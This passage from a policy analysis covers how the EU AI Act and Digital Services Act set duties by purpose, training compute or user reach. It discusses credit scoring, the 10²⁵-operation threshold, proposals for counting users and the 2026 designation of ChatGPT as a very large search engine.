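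A lender might describe its data, security and safeguards once and add a few pages on matters such as discrimination and complaints. The result is close to a single document that serves both the AI Act and data protection law. This saves writing, but the two assessments remain legally separate. The authority that enforces the AI Act always receives the results of the rights assessment, while the data protection regulator gets involved beforehand only if a high risk remains. The two authorities could disagree about the same safeguard.

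Banks get a second concession because EU financial law already regulates their internal governance. A bank that complies with those rules counts as having met the AI Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system. It keeps the system's logs with the records that financial law requires. A bank that builds its own scoring system is also the provider, and its existing governance can count towards most of the quality management system that the Act requires of providers.

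The concession does not cover human oversight, input data, telling applicants about the system or the rights assessment. Its wording is also unclear, because the paragraph it refers to combines monitoring with the duties to suspend a dangerous system and report serious incidents. A bank might argue that complying with financial law satisfies all three duties, though a careful bank would suspend and report anyway.

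Here, work done under one law counts under the other, even if neither is clearly stricter. The EU rule for capital buffers is different, because it requires a bank to hold only the higher of two amounts. The approach works well for record-keeping, since the same log can satisfy both laws. It is less safe for monitoring, because a bank's governance rules are mainly meant to keep the bank sound, and a system that treats a few hundred borrowers unfairly may never threaten the bank's finances.

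The 2026 regulation applies a similar idea to products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply there. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission will add comparable safety requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

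A deployer can take on the provider's much heavier duties without having trained a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens in three cases:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

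The last case matters most for general-purpose systems. A bank that buys a language model to summarise meetings and then sets it up to decide home loans may become the provider of a credit-scoring system. It would then have to document the system, test it and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The same could happen if staff gradually began to use the summaries to judge borrowers.

The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known weaknesses and, where relevant, access for testing. The European Union also added a penalty for breaching this duty, which can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

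However, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk. This is fair to a small company whose customer ignores the instructions, but it also gives a large developer a reason to prohibit such uses and leave the bank responsible for a model the bank cannot inspect. A bank in that position should probably choose another supplier. The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

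### Relief that follows staff and turnover

The Act also lightens some duties for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The 2026 regulation extended some of this relief to "small mid-caps", which are larger companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

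| Relief | Small and medium-sized companies | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to the organisation's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of parts of the quality management system | Yes, if the company has no partner or linked companies | No |
| Maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited practices |

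This kind of proportionality is based on what a company can afford, not on how many people are at risk. Suppose a firm with 60 employees and a turnover of €20 million sells software that scores eight million job applicants a year. It can use the shorter form, and its maximum fine for breaking the provider's main duties is €600,000. For a larger company, the maximum would be at least €15 million. A manufacturer with 5,000 employees gets no relief, even if it built its system to rank only thirty apprentices.

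Some relief is reasonable, since compliance costs tend to burden small firms most, as the GDPR's do. The Act also requires smaller providers to keep the rigour and level of protection that a high-risk system needs. But the EU's lighter rules for small banks are a safer model, because they depend on a bank's activities as well as its size. The AI Act could similarly have withheld its relief from small companies whose systems affect millions of people.

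The relief mainly helps providers. Articles 26 and 27 have no shorter version for small deployers, so the credit union must carry out every duty on the list. It does get lower maximum fines, guidance and, eventually, an automated questionnaire.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The rules for uses on the Annex III list were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because of product law have until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were slow to arrive, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. A company that follows the standards can presume it complies, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even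 if the remaining standards are late.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too, although public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore install an old scoring program in 2029 and have none of the new high-risk duties for it. The lender would keep the exemption even if it went from fifty applicants to five million, because only a significant design change would end it.

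The 2026 regulation also weakened a duty that applies to AI systems of every risk level. Since February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they must only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Which measures are suitable still depends on the staff, the setting and the people the system is used on. A short briefing might be enough for staff who use the meeting summariser, while loan officers would need to learn when to distrust a score.

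### What a purpose trigger gains and loses

A purpose trigger lets an organisation know its duties before it affects anyone. The small lender does not have to predict how many people will apply next year, and neither lender can avoid its duties by reporting fewer users or splitting its customers between two companies. The trigger also protects each applicant regardless of how many others apply, which matters because a wrongly refused mortgage does the same harm to an applicant at either lender.

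That argument supports minimum duties for every lender, but it does not rule out further duties for the largest. Their errors can overwhelm complaint services and courts, and because of their size, an outside audit costs them very little per applicant.

How the Act classifies systems also remains partly uncertain. The Commission was supposed to publish its classification guidelines, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for the final version. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

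Purpose is especially hard to establish for a general-purpose system. The Act relies on the purpose the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so providers have a reason to describe their products cautiously. Under the draft guidelines, a general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing suggest such uses. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers to exclude high-risk uses in all their materials.

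In one area, lawmakers have already based a ban on more than a system's purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban on selling such systems applies if they are intended to produce these images, or if their design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A company therefore cannot avoid the ban by calling its product a general image editor.

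The high-risk list has no such alternative test. The household chatbot is not used to decide who gets a benefit or a loan, so it would probably stay outside the high-risk class whether it had ten million users or a hundred million. The Commission could perhaps add advice on benefits under essential services, but general advice on household bills fits none of the eight areas well. The restricted research model has no listed purpose either, however much information about pathogens it contains.

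## The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, set by training compute or reach

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can apply even if a model has no listed purpose. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, lawmakers first built the Act around AI systems used in particular contexts, then added parallel rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT and similar models emerged during the negotiations. These rules bind only the model's provider, usually its developer, and not an employer that buys access to the model for its staff.

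The Act's lighter duties have a low compute threshold. Under guidelines summarised in the European Commission's answers on the Act, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) typically takes about that much compute, so even the household chatbot's small model probably qualifies. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Much heavier duties apply to systemic-risk models.

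### A presumption at 10²⁵ operations

A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge before a model exists, the Act presumes it once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for language models gives a rough estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

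Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The restricted research model is probably above the threshold and the household chatbot's model far below it, regardless of how many people use them.

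The cumulative total includes the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. The Commission also treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, so giving a version a new name does not restart the total.

Providers should estimate a model's total training compute before a large training run starts. They have two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or they learn that it will. A provider can contest the classification with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the heavier duties apply while the Commission considers the challenge. Evidence of good safeguards generally does not help, because the classification depends on the risk before safeguards.

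The provider of a systemic-risk model must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the lighter duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists penalties that include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

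### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the relevant annex, sets out seven criteria. Five concern the model itself:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
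- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- results in tests of its capabilities, including how independently it can act and what tools it can use.

The other two concern reach. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure. The other is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission must presume that it does once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

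This presumption is weaker than the one for compute. The duties apply automatically once training passes 10²⁵ operations, while reaching 10,000 business users settles only one of the points the Commission has to consider before it decides. Businesses also count toward the figure whatever they use the model for. A model that 10,000 hairdressers use to answer booking requests meets the test, but one that 50 hospital groups use to sort emergency patients does not. Since the wording refers to businesses that have the model available, an account unused since a free trial may also count.

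A provider can ask the European Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to the summary on the Commission's *Article 52* page. That rule makes sense for designations based on capability, which a model rarely loses. But users can leave within weeks, so a provider designated for reach might still have the duties months after most users had left.

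### Whether reach is enough without high capability

The Act is unclear about whether the Commission can designate a popular model with unremarkable capabilities as posing systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society. On this wording, reach matters only for highly capable models, so a weak model with 50 million users would not qualify.

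According to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a model should count as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which makes reach an alternative to capability. Yet the same sentence begins by attributing systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, so the recital is hardly consistent.

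A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, which favours the narrow reading. The best argument for the broad reading is in the binding text. Article 51 allows designation for capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the annex lists reach separately from capability. A court could reconcile the provisions by treating reach as a reason to designate a model that is fairly capable but below the compute threshold. The Commission could probably defend designating such a model. If it designated the household chatbot's model on user numbers alone, the provider would have a good chance of overturning the decision in court.

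### How researchers propose to measure reach

The most detailed proposal for using reach is *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025). They wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but it represents their views, not the Commission's. The Centre had recruited 15 outside experts to work on classifying models.

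Röttger and colleagues focus on risks that exist only because many people use the same model, mainly bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation might sway a small share of its users. That hardly matters if it has a thousand users but could influence public debate if it has 50 million. Their other examples are gender stereotypes in creative writing, the spread of American cultural norms and wrong information about climate change. None of these risks requires an advanced model or a malicious user.

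Röttger and colleagues conclude that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They think risks from reach are almost certainly materialising already, whereas there is no consensus on how likely the dangers from advanced capabilities are. Their view of scale is narrower than the one in banking, where a widely used service can do sudden damage by failing. A chatbot with 50 million users could cause a disaster without any advanced capability if it gave the same wrong advice about a medicine for a week. Röttger and colleagues set aside models used in critical settings such as healthcare and infrastructure, where such failures are most likely to be serious.

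For reach, they count only the people who interact with a model directly, by giving it an input and getting a response. They do not count people who read an AI-written article, scroll through a feed sorted by a model or receive an automated decision. If a loan officer puts an application into a language model, only the officer counts, not the applicant.

Röttger and colleagues give a practical reason for excluding indirect contact, which is that counting it would put every internet user within reach of every major model. That is true of articles and images, but decisions are easier to count. A bank, for example, knows how many applicants it has scored. A separate count of people subject to decisions would therefore be feasible and cover the part of exposure that direct reach omits.

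The basic measure is the number of registered users in the EU who send more than N requests to a model in a given period, preferably a month. For services without registration, companies would count IP addresses instead. Röttger and colleagues want N to be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

Whether the household chatbot counts as widely used could depend on N. Its 10 million users make a billion requests a year, or about eight a month each. If N were ten a month, the average user would not count. Someone who asks a single question about mixing two medicines would not count under any value of N that Röttger and colleagues recommend, although one wrong answer could harm that person. A low N works better for bias, which influences people slowly through repeated contact, than for errors.

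Röttger and colleagues reject easier ways to measure a model's reach. Downloads, search volume and press coverage show how popular a model is, but not how many people in the EU used it in a given month. Surveys don't work either, because people may know that they use ChatGPT without knowing which model or version answers them. The remaining option is reports from the companies that offer access to models. Most of these companies probably track their users already.

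A company would have to submit these monthly reports if the combined users of all its general-purpose models reached a reporting threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A second threshold, the trigger threshold, would apply to each model's total users across all companies and would probably be in the millions. EU platform law already uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users for its largest services.

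Reporting would start some months before regulators fixed either number, because nobody yet knows how users are distributed among models. A company that crossed the reporting threshold would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below it. This would make it harder to escape the duty by losing a few users for one month.

### One model offered by three companies

Counting users is harder when software, rather than a person, sends the requests. Companies build products on a model through an API (a programming interface). The company that runs the API sees one customer account, even if that customer's app has a million users. Röttger and colleagues try to correct this undercount by requiring the app's operator to report its users too.

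Suppose three companies offer the same model in the EU. The reporting threshold is 5,000 users a month, and the companies count everyone who sends more than five requests:

| Company | Kind of access | Monthly count |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Registered users of its chat app | 2,400,000 |
| Developer | Accounts on its programming interface | 8,000 |
| Cloud company | Accounts on its programming interface | 3,000 |
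| Tutoring company | Registered users of its app | 900,000 |
| Tutoring company | Internet addresses of unregistered users | 150,000 |
| Total | | 3,461,000 |

The cloud company has to report because it has 40,000 customers across all its models. The tutoring company gets the model from the developer and is one of the 8,000 accounts in the second row. If the tutoring company didn't file its own report, the regulator would see one account instead of roughly a million pupils.

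Some people appear twice. If 300,000 of the registered pupils also use the developer's chat app, each of them adds two to the total. If the 150,000 internet addresses belong to only 100,000 pupils, who study both at home and on their phones, there are another 50,000 too many. Removing both errors leaves 3,111,000. (An address can also hide users, since a whole school may share one.)

The official total leaves out people who use the model only through small apps. Suppose that 400 of the cloud company's customers each run an app with 1,500 users. Each app is below the reporting threshold, so these 600,000 users are not counted. If none of them use anything else in the table, about 3.7 million people use the model, and the official total is about 7 per cent too low. If the duties applied from 3.5 million users, this undercount would exempt the model.

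Counting users twice inflates the total by about a tenth in this example, though Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. The errors partly cancel out, but only by luck. An error of this size would hardly matter for a model with 40 million users, but it would give a developer close to the threshold grounds to dispute the count.

The definition of a model could make a bigger difference. Röttger and colleagues discuss user counts for specific model versions. If a developer moved half its users to a new version, both versions might fall below the threshold. The Commission treats versions from one initial training run as the same model, which would prevent this if it applied to user counts as well as compute.

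### Users of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can see how often people download it from a particular site, but cannot reliably estimate the number of users from this, because one download may sit unused on a laptop while another serves every customer of a large bank.

Röttger and colleagues therefore count users where they gain access to the model. Every company that hosts an open-weight model, whether for the public or only for its employees, would report its own users of that model to the regulator, which would add up the reports. For example, Replicate, which offers access to Meta's Llama models, would report the users of each one, and Meta would not have to estimate them.

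Individuals who run a model only for themselves would not report. Röttger and colleagues doubt that there are enough of them to matter when the threshold is in the millions, and requiring them to report would be impractical anyway. The proposal does not settle the harder case of an app that runs a model entirely on customers' phones. The app's maker may have millions of users but never see a request, unless the phones send back usage statistics.

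Thousands of companies may adapt a popular open-weight model, and a regulator also has to know whether their users count as users of the original. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 10²⁵, far more than an ordinary company uses to adapt a model. This suggests that most users of adapted versions would count towards the original.

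This produces a fuller count but makes the developer's duties depend on other companies' success. Suppose a university spin-off publishes a modest model and 200 hosts attract 20 million users to it. If the Commission designated the model, the spin-off would have to assess and reduce its systemic risks, although it could not update or withdraw the copies that the hosts run. It could publish a better version and ask them to switch. The hosts could add filters or warnings immediately, but the Act's chapter on models puts duties only on providers, and hosting a model does not by itself make a company its provider. Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave open whether the Act allows regulators to demand the monthly reports.

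### Duties designed mainly for dangerous capabilities

Even with a perfect count, designation would be of limited use if the duties it triggered addressed the wrong risks. Röttger and colleagues looked for this problem in the third draft of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply. The draft singled out four types of systemic risk, all linked to advanced capabilities. It listed discrimination and damage to democratic processes only among further risks that a provider might consider.

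They nevertheless found most of the commitments general enough to work for reach as well. For instance, a provider has to write a report on its model's risks, which could include tests for political or gender bias. Protection against theft is less useful for reach. It could prevent a catastrophe with the restricted research model, but a thief who stole the household chatbot's model would gain little, since similar models are cheap. The chatbot's users would benefit more from regular checks on its answers about benefits and medicines, a working complaints service and quick corrections.

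The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a broader range of risks than the draft's main four, including harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Manipulation and rights violations can both grow with the number of users, so the Commission could ask the provider of a very popular model to examine them.

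Röttger and colleagues leave open whether reach should become a trigger in practice. They warn that it would extend the heaviest duties to weaker models, which might dilute the focus on the most critical risks. It would also require regulators to understand both weapons risks and social bias, and could make the law more politically contentious. These are good reasons to give widely used models a separate, lighter set of duties. The current Act has no such set, so a designated provider must meet all of the heaviest duties.

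### The case for compute and how it has aged

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was then the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, can be quantified, is available early in a model's life and can be verified by outsiders.

Reach is a worse measure than training compute on most of these points. A user count is available only after release, depends on choices such as N, and relies on data that only the companies offering the model have. The company that rents out the chips can potentially check a training compute figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Compute is also harder to manipulate around a reporting date. A chatbot company can discourage casual users for a month, much as a bank can let derivatives lapse in December.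 A developer can't undo operations it has already performed, though it can stop training just below the threshold.

The correlation between training compute and capability has become the weakest part of the argument. Heim himself co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later report, also for the Joint Research Centre. It still rates compute as the best available proxy before a model is in use, but finds that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened.

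One cause is that training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would then take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, so a model could have it and stay well below the threshold. Meanwhile, developers can afford larger training runs, so more models pass 10²⁵ without being near the most advanced.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find every model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because the ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. If the aim is to find the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and recommend using compute to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. The Act's definition also compares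 a model with the most advanced ones. But under a relative test, a model can leave the class because competitors have overtaken it, even though it is no less capable than before.

Another cause is the computation a model uses while it answers, which can add to its abilities but not to its training total. When Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, reasoning models, which work on a problem at length before answering, were new, and most developers disclosed little about how they trained them. The method has since become common, so their warning is more important now.

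Training on another model's output weakens the link further. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens of worked solutions. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes 10²⁴ operations. The developer then trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the solutions, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the solutions are private, the Commission counts the operations used to generate them and to train the small model, but not those used to train the large one. The small model's total is 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold, although it may have learned a good deal from a model trained with five times the threshold.

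Even with these problems, reach is no better than compute as a measure of dangerous capability, because a user count contains no information about capability. Direct testing is a more promising supplement. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from varied benchmarks into a simple measure of general capability and using it to identify the most advanced models. This measure would catch the efficient small model that the compute threshold misses. Since a model can't be tested until it has been trained, compute works best as an early warning, with tests then used to decide which models stay in the class and which others join it.

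### The threshold under review

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a decision called a delegated act. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising it.

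By April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. The Commission's undated page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". It is apparently still 10²⁵.

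With a higher threshold, providers whose models are no longer close to the most advanced would not have to contest their classification one by one. The Commission's power to designate models would also become more important, because the Commission would need it to cover any model below the new threshold that was still dangerous or very widely used.

The Commission's use of the power so far is less clear. When it announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it mentioned no designation, for reach or for any other reason, so a prominent designation before then is unlikely but possible. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, had only recently held its first meeting.

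The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about their heavier duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats later versions from the same initial training run as the same model, so some releases that look new may still benefit from this delay.

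## ChatGPT and other chatbots regulated by number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes heavy duties on services with many users, regardless of how capable their technology is. The Act covers online services that carry, store or find other people's content. The European Commission designates a search engine or an online platform, such as a social network or marketplace, as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. This designation triggers the extra duties. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*.

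The DSA figure counts the users of one service, while reach under Annex XIII of the AI Act concerns a model. If a tutoring company builds its own app on OpenAI's model, its pupils are not counted in ChatGPT's total.

### Ten months from the first figure to the decision

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months, according to Jahangir's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2025). That was well over twice the threshold. The Commission aimed to finish its procedure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but finished at the end of August, more than ten months after OpenAI reported the first figure. By then OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million search users, 32 per cent more. PPC Land's *ChatGPT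 faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) lists Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, as the only other search engines in the class.

The Commission first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is, which probably explains part of the delay. In April 2023, a Commission official thought future AI legislation was more likely than the DSA to cover systems like ChatGPT. The official expected the DSA to matter when such a system became part of a very large service such as Bing or YouTube, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. ChatGPT later gained web search, and the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission now calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

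Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and that the law should treat search engines as hosting services. Search engines would then have to let people report illegal content and act on the reports.

### What OpenAI must do by January 2027

OpenAI has four months from the notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must:

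- assess the systemic risks of its service every year, and again before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them;
- take measures to reduce those risks;
- pay for an independent audit every year;
- give approved researchers access to data for studying the risks and the safeguards;
- publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows, which ChatGPT began to carry in Europe in August 2026.

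The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. To reduce the risk to elections, OpenAI might test whether ChatGPT gives the right voting dates in every EU language, correct any errors and have an auditor check the work. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission supervises the service together with the media regulator of Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base.

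Researcher access could prove the most useful of these duties, since outsiders have so far mostly had to rely on what OpenAI chooses to publish. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers without special approval, including those at non-profits, also have a right to data publicly accessible on the service.

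### Whether the duties cover chat without search

The 159.1 million are people who use ChatGPT's search feature, but the chatbot can also answer from its model alone. A teenager might ask it about tomorrow's train strike, which makes it search the web, and then spend two hours telling it how lonely she feels, which it answers without searching. Nobody has settled whether the DSA's extra duties, which clearly cover the first conversation, also cover the second.

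Earlier designations point towards a narrow reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp because of the 51.7 million people who use Channels, a feature for public broadcasts.

The argument for a wider reading comes from Article 34, which requires a company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems". The Commission also says it gains investigative powers over the functions behind the designated services and, where applicable, "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as such a system. Even if chat doesn't qualify, they expect the risk assessment to cover the model behind the search answers, because its training and its ranking of sources affect what people read.

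The wider reading is more convincing for ChatGPT than it would be for WhatsApp. Private WhatsApp messages pass between people, while one company's AI writes all of ChatGPT's answers, with or without a web search. A single conversation can mix the two, so a supervisor who looked only at search would see only parts of it. The Commission may still prefer to test the narrower reading first, since OpenAI could challenge the wider one in court.

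### A small share of 800 million people

Much of the worry about chatbots and mental health concerns conversations that need no web search. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), which gives these worldwide totals:

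| Signs in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Adding weekly user counts over a year would inflate the total even more, because the same person may come back every week.

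A doctor with 1,800 patients who all used ChatGPT weekly would expect two or three of them to fall in the first row. That is too few for a single practice to notice a pattern, but OpenAI, with 800 million users, has to plan for more than a million such people a week.

None of this shows that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have opened it for that reason. The figures also don't show whether its answers led people to call a helpline or made them feel worse. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and do not use the chatbot, or compare users before and after a change to it. Courts have to consider the question separately for each person. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT now form a single proceeding in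 California.

The estimated count is also uncertain. OpenAI explains that its system has to produce some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, as a medical test for a rare disease does. If 800,000 of the 800 million users discuss suicidal plans, a system that finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would flag 720,000 people correctly and 799,200 by mistake. Real cases that the system misses, by contrast, lower the estimate.

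The figures are still good evidence of exposure. A company that knows it is talking to very many people in danger has reason to take care over its answers, whether or not it helped cause the danger. It can also help many of them with one change. OpenAI estimates that an update cut by 65 per cent the rate at which answers about suicide and self-harm fell short of its own standards. If 5 per cent (an invented figure) of the 1.2 million people had been getting such answers, the update would have reduced their number from 60,000 to 21,000 a week.

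OpenAI wrote the standards and did the measuring. The clinicians it asked to grade answers agreed with one another in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so even experts would sometimes have scored the update differently. Auditors and outside researchers could check the result under the DSA if its duties extend to chat.

### Courts and the counting of users

Zalando, a German online shop, challenged in court how the Commission counts users. It sells clothes itself and lets other companies sell on its site, but only hosting those other sellers makes it a platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of the site's visitors, more than 83 million a month. Zalando claimed about 30 million, a figure it calculated from the value of the other companies' sales.

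In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission against Zalando. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), some items had a single product page regardless of who sold them, and shoppers learned the seller's name only after, for example, choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen information from other sellers, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. Sales would have been a poor measure of how many had, because someone can look at many products from other sellers and then buy only from Zalando.

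Under the ruling, missing records count against the company, so if a chatbot company could not separate its search users from the rest, the Commission could probably count all its users. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that it would appeal and complained that the law applies unevenly without a common method of counting.

A common method for estimating user numbers does exist, but its purpose is to set supervision fees. Very large services pay the Commission an annual fee that depends on their user numbers, and for the 2023 fees the Commission estimated those numbers from data that outside companies supplied. Meta and TikTok sued. A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *the General Court annuls the Commission’s decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025). It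 held that the method was too important for the Commission to adopt in decisions about individual companies and belonged in a delegated act, which sets general rules.

Both companies still had to pay. The court found no error in that obligation and kept the decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could redo them properly. It also upheld the Commission's right to adopt a common method, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. But it did not decide whether outside data are a fair way to measure users, as Tar and Newman (2025) pointed out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*. Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat have brought new cases over the fees, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

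So the Commission can designate a company based on the company's own figure but set its fee using an estimate from other firms' data, and the two numbers may differ. PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes the companies' figures without endorsing their methods. A single method would make services easier to compare, but outside firms can probably see only that someone opened ChatGPT, not whether it searched the web.

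### One assessment first, then a second supervisor

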